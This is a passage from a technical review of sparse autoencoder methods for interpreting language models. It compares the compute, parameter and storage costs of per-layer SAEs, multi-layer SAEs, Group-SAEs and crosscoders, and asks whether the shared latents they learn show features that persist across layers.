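Karvonen and colleagues provide another kind of evidence that a dictionary can miss features present in its layer. They compared types of SAE on activations from the same layer, so any feature that one type isolated was available to the others. Matryoshka SAEs, which train part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest, separated concepts much better than the other types, although their reconstructions were slightly worse. The difference must come from the dictionaries, and choosing among them by reconstruction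 error would have favored the types that separated concepts less well.

Some London boroughs have no latent in Anthropic's largest dictionary, but it is less certain that the dictionary failed to learn features that were present. Claude 3 Sonnet could list these boroughs, but that doesn't establish that its middle layer represents each one along its own direction when the model reads the name. A probe trained to recognise each borough at that layer would help to settle the question.

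Telling an absent feature from a spread one requires probes at more than one place. In the earlier toy case, where layers 5 and 6 each write part of a sarcasm feature, a probe on either output alone can't isolate sarcasm, but a probe that reads both can. The pattern of results differs for each explanation:

| Where the probe reads | Absent at layer 5, written by layer 6 | Present at layer 5, unlearned | Spread over layers 5 and 6 |
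|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after layer 5 | Fails | Succeeds | Partly succeeds |
| Output of layer 6 alone | Succeeds | May fail | Partly succeeds |
| Outputs of layers 5 and 6 together | Succeeds | May fail | Succeeds |
| Stream after layer 6 | Succeeds | Succeeds, unless layer 6 erases it | Succeeds |

When a feature goes unlearned, a probe on the layer outputs may fail because a much earlier layer wrote the feature. Running these probes on Llama would test a guess by He and colleagues that SAEs on single sublayers do worse in that model because each sublayer writes only a fraction of a feature.

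Probe results can also be misleading. A probe might succeed by combining several features that the model never combines, in which case there was no single feature for the SAE to find. It might also fail because there are too few labels or the labels are noisy. To show that the model uses what the probe found, a researcher has to change the activation along the probe's direction and check that the model's behaviour changes as expected.

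## What each strategy costs

Training a dictionary takes two kinds of computation: running the language model on text to get its activations, and fitting the dictionary to them. Ghilardi and colleagues call the cost of the first $A$ and the cost of the second $T$, and measure both in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One run of the model produces the activations of every layer, so separate dictionaries at all $L$ layers cost

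$$A + LT$$

A single-site SAE takes at most $A + T$ compute. It usually takes less because the model's forward pass can stop at the SAE's layer, so the total for a middle layer is roughly $A/2 + T$. Covering all $L$ layers takes less than $L$ times the compute of covering one, provided that all the dictionaries share one run of the model. Training them one at a time without saving the activations requires running the model $L$ times.

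Training compute $T$ grows with the number of latents and the number of training vectors, the two quantities that Anthropic's scaling law balances. The strategies are easier to compare if both are held fixed at first.

### One model, six designs

Nearly all of an SAE's parameters are in its encoder and decoder matrices, which each have $n \times d$ entries. Ghilardi and colleagues take Llama 3.1 8B as an example. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so an expansion factor of 32 gives 131,072 latents and

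$$2nd = 2 \times 131{,}072 \times 4{,}096 \approx 1.07 \text{ billion parameters}$$

Together, 32 such SAEs, one for each layer, have about 34 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the model.

The table below extends the example to the other designs. Every dictionary has 131,072 latents, the model processes a billion tokens, and each number in the activations takes four bytes. The choice of 12 groups is arbitrary.

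| Design | Compute | Parameters | Training vectors | Activations, if stored | Latents to interpret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-site SAE | at most $A + T$ | 1.07 billion | 1 billion | 16 TB | 131,072 |
| Per-layer SAEs | $A + 32T$ | 34 billion | 32 billion | 524 TB | 4.2 million |
| Multi-layer SAE, every layer at every token | $A + 32T$ | 1.07 billion | 32 billion | 524 TB | 131,072 |
| Multi-layer SAE, one random layer per token | $A + T$ | 1.07 billion | 1 billion | 16 TB | 131,072 |
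| Group-SAEs, 12 groups | $A + 12T$ | 13 billion | 12 billion | 197 TB | 1.6 million |
| Acausal crosscoder | $A + 32T$ | 34 billion | 1 billion sets of 32 | 524 TB | 131,072 |

The standard multi-layer SAE takes as much compute as the per-layer set, as Lawson and colleagues acknowledge, because every layer's vector still has to pass through a dictionary of the same width. But its weights take up only about 4 GB at four bytes per parameter, compared with 137 GB for the per-layer set. It also has far fewer latents to interpret, which saves human effort and money. Even automated interpretation can cost thousands of dollars, according to work that Ghilardi and colleagues cite. Part of that saving is lost if a shared latent means different things at different layers and needs a description for each.

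The crosscoder has as few latents as the multi-layer SAE but as many parameters as a full set of per-layer SAEs, since each latent has its own directions at every layer. In Anthropic's experiments, at large compute budgets, it also needed about twice the compute of per-layer SAEs to reach the same loss.

Crosscoders become much more expensive if the number of latents grows with the number of layers. Suppose a weakly causal crosscoder has $m$ latents for each layer. Since a latent writes to its own layer and all later ones, the crosscoder has $mL$ encoder directions and

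$$m\,(L + (L-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{mL(L+1)}{2}$$

decoder directions. With four layers, that makes $14m$ directions in total, compared with $8m$ for four separate SAEs. With all 32 layers of Llama it makes $560m$, compared with $64m$, and a crosscoder with 131,072 latents per layer would have about 300 billion parameters.

When McDougall and colleagues built the crosscoders for Gemma Scope 2, they found that in a simple implementation, both parameters and FLOPs grow with the square of the number of layers. Their code skips inactive latents, so FLOPs grow only roughly linearly, but the parameters still have to fit in memory, so they split the decoder across many devices. These demands help explain why their crosscoders read only four layers. Starting from single-layer SAEs shortens training, but a team without them would have to train them first.

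### Grouping similar layers

Group-SAEs are a compromise between one dictionary per layer and one for all layers. Ghilardi and colleagues sort similar layers into $G$ groups and train one dictionary per group, which takes $A + GT$ compute.

To decide which layers are similar, they run 10 million tokens through the model and compute the average angular distance between the residual-stream vectors of every pair of layers:

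$$d(x_i, x_j) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite vectors. It ignores length, and the training loss in effect does too, because it divides the error by the variance.

A clustering algorithm then groups the layers. Each layer starts as its own group. At every step, the algorithm measures the distance between the two farthest-apart layers in each pair of groups and merges the pair with the smallest distance. It stops when $G$ groups remain.

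That leaves the choice of $G$. Let $D_g$ be the largest distance between any two layers in group $g$. Ghilardi and colleagues average it over the groups and call the result the average maximum angular distance (AMAD):

$$\text{AMAD}(G) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g$$

$G$, the number of groups, is set to the smallest value that keeps the AMAD below 0.2, or an angle of 36 degrees. In Pythia-160M, the AMAD is 0.450 with one group, 0.231 with five and 0.179 with six, so $G$ is six. The groups are layers 0–1, 2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10. Layer 11, the last layer, is not in any group and needs its own SAE.

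Ghilardi and colleagues chose the value of 0.2 after plotting reconstruction error and loss increase against AMAD for three Pythia models. Both rose faster beyond about 0.2. They measured the rule's savings on the same three models, so it still needs testing on other model families, as they acknowledge.

The average can also hide groups whose layers are less alike than the threshold suggests. In Pythia-160M, layer 2 is alone in its group and adds a distance of zero to the average, so the five pairs must average about 0.215, which is over the threshold.

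### What grouping saves

The compute figures below are in units of $10^{18}$ FLOPs, for a billion tokens and an expansion factor of 16. The last column is recalculated with an SAE for the final layer added to the grouped set.

| Model | Layers | Groups | Per-layer SAEs | Group-SAEs | Reported saving | Saving with a last-layer SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.77 | 42.5% | 35% |
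| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 4.73 | 2.21 | 53.3% | 50% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 12.48 | 5.77 | 53.7% | 48% |

One can recover $A$ and $T$ from any row. For Pythia-410M, the two totals differ by 15 dictionaries, so

$$T = \frac{4.73 - 2.21}{24 - 9} = 0.168, \qquad A = 2.21 - 9 \times 0.168 \approx 0.70$$

The compute for a single-site SAE of the same size is therefore at most 0.70 + 0.17 = 0.87, or about 0.52 at a middle layer. The full set of 24 takes five to nine times as much, because running the model accounts for most of the compute for the first dictionary and none of the compute for the others. For the same reason, even a single group for all layers would save only 82 percent.

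The calculation uses 24 layers, although the groups cover only 23, because the published totals are consistent only with that count. With all layers counted, $T$ is ten operations per latent, dimension and token in all three models, and $A$ is close to what each model's size would suggest. If the last layer is left out, the three rows are inconsistent. So the reported savings seem to come from comparing SAEs for every layer with groups that omit the last one. Correcting for this doesn't change the conclusion much for the two larger models, but it noticeably reduces the saving for the smallest.

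By the same rough arithmetic, training one of the earlier example's dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B takes about 5.4 billion operations per token, at ten operations per latent per dimension. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token, so $A$ is about $3T$. The per-layer set then takes about $35T$ and a single-site SAE at most $4T$, so the ratio is about nine instead of 32. Wider dictionaries raise $T$ but not $A$, which brings the ratio closer to 32.

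### Quality at equal compute

The chosen Group-SAEs have an FVU about 0.015 higher than a set of full-size SAEs, one for each layer, and replacing activations with their reconstructions raises the model's loss by about 0.6 percentage points more. To see whether the same compute could be better used, Ghilardi and colleagues also tested two alternatives with the same training FLOPs. One uses the same number of groups but spaces them evenly through the model. The other keeps a dictionary for each layer but makes it smaller, with an expansion factor of about 6 instead of 16 in Pythia-410M.

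Each cell gives the FVU, followed by the loss increase as a percentage of the model's original loss. Lower is better for both.

| Approach | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups chosen by angle | 0.108, 6.01% | 0.138, 5.94% | 0.182, 6.43% |
| Evenly spaced groups | 0.114, 5.40% | 0.145, 6.01% | 0.189, 6.63% |
| Smaller SAEs at every layer | 0.115, 7.37% | 0.146, 7.10% | 0.188, 8.10% |

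Groups chosen by angle perform better than evenly spaced groups in every model except Pythia-160M, where evenly spaced groups increase the loss less. That exception probably means little, because both methods split the 11 layers into six groups made up of five pairs and one single layer. The two groupings can differ only in which layer is left alone.

For about the same total number of latents, sharing an SAE among a group of layers increases loss substantially less than training a smaller SAE for every layer. In Pythia-410M, loss increases by 7.10 percent with the smaller SAEs, 6.01 percent with evenly spaced groups and 5.94 percent with groups chosen by angle, so most of the improvement comes from sharing rather than from choosing groups by angle. Each layer can use 16,384 latents when it shares an SAE, but only about 6,000 when it has a smaller one to itself.

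The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to train a full-size SAE at every layer on fewer tokens. In Pythia-410M, the compute used for nine groups could train 24 full-size SAEs on about 470 million tokens each instead of a billion. Grouping also reduces the data from each layer. Each Group-SAE trains on a billion vectors in total, drawing one layer at random for each token, so a group of four layers gets about 250 million vectors from each. Without the fewer-token baseline, we can't tell how much of the result comes from similar layers sharing latents and how much from a billion vectors per layer being more than necessary for models this small.

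Sharing an SAE between layers doesn't seem to make the latents harder to understand. Gemini 2.0 Flash described 64 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to predict where the latents fire. The scores for the chosen groups and the per-layer SAEs differed only slightly. Ghilardi and colleagues say they used a small sample because annotating more latents was too expensive.

### Why a single shared dictionary looks both cheap and expensive

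According to Lawson and colleagues, training one dictionary on every layer costs about as much as training $L$ single-layer SAEs, and the result performs comparably. Ghilardi and colleagues found that one dictionary for all the layers they grouped was the cheapest option and reconstructed worst. These findings are compatible because the two teams trained on very different amounts of data:

| Pythia-410M, one dictionary | Lawson and colleagues | Ghilardi and colleagues |
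|---|---|---|
| Vectors per token | 24 | 1 |
| Vectors from a billion tokens | 24 billion | 1 billion |
| Vectors from each layer | 1 billion | about 43 million |
| Latents | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Active latents, $k$ | 32 | 128 |

With the values of $A$ and $T$ above, the total for the one-group dictionary is about 0.87. The total for the multi-layer SAE is about 17, nearly 20 times as much, because it is four times as wide and trains on 24 times as many vectors.

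The standards of comparison also differ. Lawson and colleagues compared their dictionary with single-layer SAEs trained on the same number of vectors from the layer in question. The one-group dictionary was trained on one twenty-third as many vectors as the SAEs it was compared with, and it had a quarter as many latents to divide among the layers.

The difference in $k$ may add to this. In the formula OpenAI fitted for GPT-4, halving the number of latents raises the part of the error that depends on width by about 12 percent at $k = 32$ active latents and 17 percent at $k = 128$. A dictionary that shares its latents among many layers might therefore fall further behind at the higher $k$, although the formula describes one layer of a different model.

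Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters most. One way to find out would be to train the one-group dictionary on 1 billion and on 23 billion vectors, with the same width and $k$, and compare both with per-layer SAEs. If the extra data brought the dictionary level with the per-layer SAEs, it had trained too little. Layers that far apart probably need their own latents if it still fell short. Until someone runs this test, a team that trains on one random layer per token to save compute can't count on the quality that Lawson and colleagues report.

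### Storing the activations

Sharing one run of the model among many dictionaries requires either training them all at once or saving the activations. Lieberum and colleagues saved the activations for Gemma Scope. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer take up about 100 TiB, so the residual stream at all 42 layers takes up about 4 PiB. All the sites in the 2B and 9B models together take up about 17 PiB.

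Saving activations to disk is still cheaper for a team that expects to experiment, because the team can retrain any dictionary with a different sparsity without generating them again. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They would generate activations during training instead if disk space were short, reading from disk were too slow, or they knew the exact settings in advance.

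Disk speed can be a problem because an SAE is so shallow that it gets through training data quickly. For a dictionary with 131,000 latents, a training step on 4,096 activation vectors takes 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate, 8 billion tokens take about a day, and the disks have to supply more than 1 GiB per second throughout. Lieberum and colleagues run a shared server for each site and layer so that dictionaries with different sparsity levels can share data instead of each reading it from disk.

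Lawson and colleagues fed the activations straight to the multi-layer SAE without saving them, which suits a design where one dictionary uses the activations from every layer. They trained most of their dictionaries in 12 to 24 hours on a single consumer GPU, and the largest in up to three days on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Per-layer SAEs could train this way too, but all of them would have to be in memory together. For the Llama example, memory would have to hold 34 billion parameters, plus the two extra numbers that the usual optimiser keeps for each.

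### What released suites used

Google has published two figures for the compute used for Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20 percent of GPT-3's training compute, and Google DeepMind (2024) put it at about 15 percent of Gemma 2 9B's, excluding the compute for generating distillation labels. GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs to train and Gemma 2 9B somewhat more than $4 \times 10^{23}$, so both figures come to a little over $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs.

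Covering every layer only partly explains the number of training runs. Offering several sparsity levels multiplied that number by about five on average. A team that knew which sparsity it wanted could cover every layer with far fewer runs.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and training over a trillion parameters.

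For other suites, one can work out the number of parameters from the published dimensions. At a fixed expansion factor $c$, a set of SAEs for every layer has $2cd^2L$ parameters, so its size depends on the width of the residual stream and the number of layers, not directly on the size of the model. *Qwen-Scope* shows how much this matters:

| Model | Stream dimensions | Layers | SAE parameters at $c = 16$ |
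|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 36 | 19 billion |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 64 | 54 billion |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 40 | 5 billion |

The last model, a mixture-of-experts model, has the most parameters of the three, but its residual stream is narrow, so covering all its layers takes only a tenth as many SAE parameters as for the 27B model. The Qwen team used some of that saving to release wider dictionaries for it, with an expansion factor of 64.

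Teams with less hardware have to compromise. With 14 Nvidia H20-3e GPUs, He and colleagues at Alibaba covered only part of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they trained 336 dictionaries, using two widths and two sparsity levels at three sites in each of 28 layers.

Most research groups can train a single dictionary. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which uses SAE latents to help choose language models' training data, trained one SAE on layer 27 of Qwen3-1.7B with an expansion factor of 64. This took 29 hours on four A100s, or 116 GPU hours. If each of the model's 28 layers took as long, a full set would need about 3,200 GPU hours. Such figures don't transfer well between projects, though. An SAE for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the same expansion factor and training text took 352 GPU hours, three times as many, although that model has a narrower residual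 stream and its SAE has fewer parameters.

The other way to reduce compute is to train on less text. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. It typically covers six layers of each model at six sparsity levels, and each of the 36 SAEs takes about half a gigabyte. The training runs use only 150 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for Gemma Scope. That may be enough for common features, but a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about 15 times in the training text.

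## Whether shared latents reveal features that persist

Lawson and colleagues built the MLSAE, a dictionary that reads every layer, and found that most latents that fired on a given prompt were active at a single layer, although the same latent could be active at quite different layers on other text. They had expected a latent to switch on at the layer that writes its feature and stay on, because information stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it.

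Either features don't persist across many layers in these models, or a latent can stop activating while its feature is still present. The published measurements don't fully show which is true, partly because of how persistence is defined.

### Measuring where a latent is active

Let $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ be the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$. Dividing by the sum over all layers turns these activations into a probability distribution over layers:

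$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

A latent with activations of 0, 3 and 1 at three layers has the distribution 0, 0.75, 0.25. The variance of the layer number is zero if the latent is active at only one layer, and it grows as the activity spreads. One can compute this variance for a latent on a single token, for a latent over many tokens, or for all latents and tokens together. Lawson and colleagues compare the three with two ratios:

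$$R_{\text{latent}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\text{Var}(L)}, \qquad R_{\text{token}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J)]}$$

$R_{\text{latent}}$ is high if individual latents activate at many different layers over a long text. $R_{\text{token}}$ is high if much of that spread across layers occurs on a single token, as persistence requires.

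Two latents in a four-layer model show the difference:

| Latent | Active on token 1 | Active on token 2 | Variance on one token | Variance over both tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | 0 | 2.25 |
| B | Layers 1 to 4, equally | Layers 1 to 4, equally | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Latent A has a mean layer of 2.5, and each token is 1.5 layers away from it, so its variance over both tokens is $1.5^2 = 2.25$. This is higher than B's variance, yet only B persists. The variance averaged over the two latents is 0.625 on one token and 1.75 over both, so $R_{\text{token}}$ is 36 percent. $R_{\text{latent}}$ is 100 percent because the latents have the same mean layer, so all the variance is within them.

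### What the ratios show

Over 10 million tokens, $R_{\text{latent}}$ was between 54 and 88 percent for MLSAEs with an expansion factor of 64 and $k = 32$, while $R_{\text{token}}$ was about 1 to 10 percent. According to the paper's abstract, the variance over many tokens is about two orders of magnitude greater than the variance on one. That matches the 1 percent end of the $R_{\text{token}}$ range, but 10 percent is a difference of one order of magnitude.

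The high $R_{\text{latent}}$ means that knowing which latent fired explains less than half of the variation in layer. Latents like A also produce a high $R_{\text{latent}}$, so it is not evidence of persistence. A model might compute the same feature earlier on some tokens than on others. A latent might also represent unrelated features at different depths, as in the earlier toy case where one direction represented French at layer 8 and quotation at layer 9.

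The low $R_{\text{token}}$ sounds as though hardly any latent stays on for more than a layer. In a shallow model that is about right, but in a deep one it doesn't follow. A latent that is equally active over $w$ consecutive layers has a variance of $(w^2 - 1)/12$. If activity is spread evenly over the 24 layers of Pythia-410M, the total variance is $575/12 \approx 47.9$. Taking the low end of both published ranges, the average variance on one token would be

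$$47.9 \times 0.54 \times 0.01 \approx 0.26$$

which is what a run of two layers gives. The high ends give $47.9 \times 0.88 \times 0.10 \approx 4.2$, equivalent to a run of about seven layers. For the six layers of Pythia-70M, the same calculation allows a run of two layers at most. These are averages, so a few long-lasting latents could raise them while most latents fire at one layer. The heatmap for the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave" suggests such a mixture, with far more latents confined to one layer than in the heatmap for 10 million tokens.

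$R_{\text{token}}$ also penalises latents that switch on at different depths on different tokens. Suppose a latent is active at layers 1 to 4 on one token and layers 5 to 8 on another. It lasts four layers each time, but the variance of its active layers is 1.25 on each token and 5.25 overall, so its ratio is 24 percent. A survival rate would measure persistence more directly, as the share of latents active at layer 8 on a token that are still active at layer 9 on the same token.

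The heatmaps for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B look much like those for Pythia, although a larger share of Llama's latents are active only at the first layer.

### Measures that point the other way

$R_{\text{latent}}$ rises with the size of the language model and with the expansion factor. Lawson and colleagues tried two other measures of how many layers a latent uses, but both fall as the dictionary gets wider.

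One measure of sharing is the fraction of the model's layers at which a latent fires on more than 10,000 of the 10 million tokens, or 0.1 percent. The paper's text reports that this fraction declines as model size increases, but the figure caption reports no clear trend. The threshold is also a problem because it makes the measure depend on dictionary width. With $k$ active latents out of $n$, the average latent fires on a fraction $k/n$ of the vectors at each layer. For Pythia-70M that is 32/32,768, or 0.098 percent, almost exactly the threshold. Doubling the width halves this average rate, so many latents drop below the threshold even if they still use the same layers. The paper acknowledges that the result depends strongly on the threshold.

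Entropy doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on the order of the layers. It is zero for a latent active at one layer and reaches its maximum, $\ln n_L$, for a latent equally active at all $n_L$ layers. In the example above, A has an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ and B has $\ln 4 = 1.39$, so B ranks higher than A, the reverse of their order by variance. Average entropy, divided by its maximum, rises slightly with model size but falls with dictionary width. Wider dictionaries may therefore have latents that use fewer layers, spaced farther apart.

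Like $R_{\text{latent}}$, both alternative measures pool activity over many tokens. B would rank higher by entropy even if it fired at only one layer per token, as long as it fired at all four layers equally often across tokens.

### How similar neighbouring layers are

If the residual stream barely changed from one layer to the next, latents would have to persist. To measure how much it changes, Lawson and colleagues subtracted the average vector at each layer and computed the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at adjacent layers. The similarity increases with model size, as they had expected, which is consistent with the rise in $R_{\text{latent}}$.

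The angles that Ghilardi and colleagues used to group layers give a sense of scale. The first merge in their clustering joins the two most similar layers, and the last grouping contains the two least similar. Converted to degrees, these distances are:

| Model | Closest pair of layers | Farthest pair of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | about 34° | 81° |
| Pythia-410M | about 28° | 86° |
| Pythia-1B | about 25° | 83° |

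In all three models, the two layers with the smallest angle between them are adjacent. A latent might well stay active from one layer to the next across an angle of 25 or 30 degrees, but it would be surprising for one to stay active through the whole model, because the most distant layers are almost at right angles.

However, these angles can't show whether any feature has changed direction. For example, if the stream is $(3, 0)$ and the next layer adds $(0, 3)$, the vector turns by 45 degrees. The turn comes entirely from the new content, and the old feature still has strength 3 along the same axis.

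### The tuned-lens test

To allow for changes in direction, Lawson and colleagues translated each layer's activations into something closer to the last layer's coordinates before encoding them. They used the tuned lens, which Belrose and others introduced in 2023 for reading a model's predictions from its middle layers. Each layer $\ell$ has a learned matrix $W_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$:

$$x' = x + W_\ell x + b_\ell, \qquad \hat{x} = (I + W_\ell)^{-1}(\hat{x}' - b_\ell)$$

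The SAE encodes $x'$, and the second formula converts its output $\hat{x}'$ back into the layer's own coordinates. If drift were the main reason latents switch off, translation should keep them on longer.

$R_{\text{latent}}$ fell to between 37 and 41 percent and hardly changed with the expansion factor. $R_{\text{token}}$ rose, and the heatmaps for a single prompt became somewhat more spread out. The rise in $R_{\text{token}}$ could reflect more persistence, but part of it may come from a smaller denominator, the variance within latents. If that variance falls from 70 to 40 percent of an unchanged total, $R_{\text{token}}$ rises by a factor of 1.75 even if nothing changes on individual tokens. Lawson and colleagues call the increase in multi-layer activity in the heatmaps modest and conclude that their findings remain qualitatively similar.

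This is only weak evidence against drift. Belrose's maps are trained so that the translated activations predict the same next token as the full model. This training doesn't push the maps to align a feature that hardly affects the next token, such as the language of a quotation that ended a page ago. The translation also halved the loss increase from reconstruction for Pythia-70M but doubled it for Pythia-410M. The affine maps of Poduval and colleagues would be a better test because they predict a layer's whole activation vector from an earlier layer's.

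### Group-SAEs and crosscoders

Ghilardi and colleagues repeated the analysis for dictionaries that each cover one group of similar layers. Over a million tokens, latents usually peaked at one layer but were also active at its neighbours. Their activity was more spread out in larger models and in early layers. Latents that peaked at the first or last layer of a group were more specific to that layer, which may be a side effect of grouping. If a feature lasts from layer 5 to layer 8 and the group starts at layer 8, its latent will look specific to layer 8.

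Because these distributions combine many tokens, they show that similar layers can share latents, which is enough for a Group-SAE, but not that a latent stays active from layer to layer at any one token. Ghilardi and colleagues also compared decoder directions and found that an ordinary SAE's latents were most similar to those of the Group-SAE covering its layer. So even with grouping, dictionaries learn directions that suit their part of the model.

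Crosscoder results seem more favourable to persistence. In a random sample of 50 latents, Lindsey and colleagues found that decoder length sometimes drops suddenly on either side of the peak layer but often declines gradually. If decoder length measured whether a feature is present at a layer, many features would persist through much of the model.

But these lengths are the same for every token, so they can't show how long a feature lasted on any particular one. Lindsey and colleagues also caution that a gradual rise may not reflect cross-layer superposition, since one layer could produce the whole feature and the next could amplify it.

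*fmxcoders* gives another reason to distrust decoder lengths. In ten example latents from its masked crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, norm coherence ranges only from 5.5 to 7.4 out of 8, while functional coherence ranges from 1.0 to 7.1. Decoder lengths are spread across layers to a similar degree in all ten latents, so they can't distinguish lasting features from brief ones.

The same caution applies to cross-layer transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how much of each latent's decoder norm goes to later layers. The share is generally above 0.8 for latents that don't resemble a single MLP neuron, and about 0.5 for a separate group of late-layer latents that do. A high share means the latent helps predict what later MLPs write, but those MLPs might be refreshing the feature, responding to it or cancelling it.

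The directions are more informative than the lengths. Lindsey and colleagues describe one example latent whose direction is fairly stable wherever it is strong, another whose direction changes about as quickly as it fades, and a third that stays strong throughout the model while its direction changes rapidly. This third feature would look short-lived in an MLSAE.

### Four reasons a latent might switch off

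Suppose an MLSAE latent for legal language fires on a token at layer 8 and is silent at layer 9. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The content has changed, because layer 9 cancelled the feature.
- The feature is still there, but its direction has drifted away from the one the latent detects.
- The feature is still there in the same direction, but $k$ other latents now have higher scores, so the TopK rule sets this one to zero.
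- The dictionary has learned separate latents for the same feature at different layers, and another one has taken over.

Each makes different predictions about layer 9, which one can test with a probe for legal language, trained either on layer 9 itself or on layer 8 and then reused:

| Explanation | Probe trained at layer 9 | Probe reused from layer 8 | Latent's score before TopK | Another latent for legal language |
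|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content has changed | Fails | Fails | Low | None |
| Direction has drifted | Succeeds | Fails | Low | Probably, in a different direction |
| TopK competition | Succeeds | Succeeds | Just below the cutoff | Not needed |
| Latents split by layer | Succeeds | Succeeds | Low | Yes, in a similar direction |

Real latents may fit more than one row. For example, a small drift could lower a latent's score just enough for the TopK rule to exclude it. The test would also need many latents, because a concept that researchers can label for a probe may persist more than the average latent.

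Some content clearly changes with depth. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that latents that fire very often mostly track the structure of the text in early layers, its meaning in middle layers, and the model's output in the last layers. But new content can appear without the old content disappearing. It would be odd if layers cancelled nearly every feature as soon as it appeared. The predecessors that Laptev and colleagues found for late latents in Gemma 2 2B also suggest that content lasts.

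Drift has the best direct support, because crosscoder latents change direction even between layers where they remain strong. Lawson and colleagues also consider drift a significant obstacle, perhaps together with the increasing size of each layer's changes to the residual stream. The tuned-lens result is the main evidence against drift, but that test could easily have missed drift in features unrelated to the next token.

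TopK competition could explain much of why a latent stops firing at later layers, because vectors in the residual stream grow with depth and the MLSAE rescales them to a standard size before encoding. Suppose a feature contributes 4 units to a vector of length 20 at layer 5. If no later layer changes the feature and the vector has length 80 at layer 15, the feature is a quarter as strong after rescaling as it was at layer 5. Its latent may no longer be among the top 32, even though the feature still contributes 4 units to the stream.

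As this explanation would predict, average entropy tends to rise with $k$, and the number of active layers also rises up to a point. But this is weak evidence, because a larger $k$ makes latents fire more often whether or not the explanation is right. One could test it without training anything, by taking a finished MLSAE and recording each latent's score at every layer before the TopK rule applies. Lawson and colleagues have released their models, so this would take little compute. If most silent latents ranked between 33rd and 100th, the cutoff would largely explain why latents are active at so few layers.

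The MLSAE's decoder contains few near-copies, which is evidence against a feature being split into separate latents with the same direction for each layer. But splitting could explain why entropy falls with width, since a wider dictionary can use more latents per feature. If the split latents also point in different directions, the search for copies would have missed them, and splitting is hard to distinguish from drift. Either way, the feature persists, and a researcher has to match latents within the dictionary to follow it.

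### Causal tests

Probes show what information is present, but finding out whether the later representation depends on the earlier one requires an intervention. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing persistence this way, although it uses separate dictionaries at each layer. It examines latents that fire on a single word and its variants, because there is little doubt about what such latents represent.

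To remove a latent with activation $f$ and decoder direction $d$, Cho and colleagues subtract $f d$ from the stream $x$ and run the remaining layers. They record the change in the model's final score for the word. They also apply the model's output matrix to the stream at later layers (the "logit lens") to see whether the word has become less prominent there. As a control, they remove other latents of similar strength.

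At 178 of the 208 layers tested, removing a single-word latent lowered the word's final score significantly more than removing a control did. With Gemma Scope and another family of SAEs on Gemma models, removals at 92 to 100 percent of layers also significantly affected the readout of at least one later layer. So information about the word travels to later layers, including in Gemma 2 2B, one of the models where MLSAE latents seemed short-lived.

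Early removals caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption at later layers as late removals did. Part of this difference is probably because an early layer in a 26-layer model has about seven times as many layers after it as a late one. But late removals had a larger effect on the final output.

With Llama Scope, removals had a significant downstream effect at only 31 to 34 percent of layers. After a latent was removed, the word usually remained easy to read at the same layer, with its rank staying within twice its previous value (or within the top five) for 96 to 98 percent of latents. Evidently, other latents or the part of the stream that the SAE doesn't reconstruct carried the same information. An inactive latent is therefore poor evidence that a feature has gone, at least with these dictionaries. The Llama Scope dictionaries were applied to Llama-based models and the others to Gemma,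 so the difference in results may come from the models. Cho and colleagues suspect that the SAEs' training recipe is the cause, but caution that the data and width also vary in their comparison.

The same study found that representations change sharply at the start of the model. In GPT-2 small, 86.8 percent of latents at layer 0 have no match at layer 1, even with a lenient cosine cutoff of 0.3, compared with 16 percent from layer 1 to layer 2. Layer 0 here is the embedding, which the MLSAE leaves out, so this change can't explain why MLSAE latents in GPT-2 persist for so few layers. In Gemma 2 2B, 82.8 percent of latents lack a match at the first step, 51.9 percent at the second, and fewer than 5 percent at later steps. Single-word latents persist more strongly than others, so results for them probably overstate how many layers a typical feature persists for.

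These interventions can't distinguish drift from competition or splitting, because the logit lens measures the word's prominence, not the state of any latent. It would be more informative to subtract an MLSAE latent's contribution at layer 8 and record how every latent's score changes at layer 9, before the TopK rule is applied. If the feature persists in the same direction, the latent's own score at layer 9 should fall, even where it was already too low to make the top $k$. If the feature has drifted, the largest drop should be in a different latent, on the same tokens each time. If layer 9 normally cancels the feature, the scores should hardly change, because removing the feature at layer 8 leaves layer 9 with nothing to cancel.

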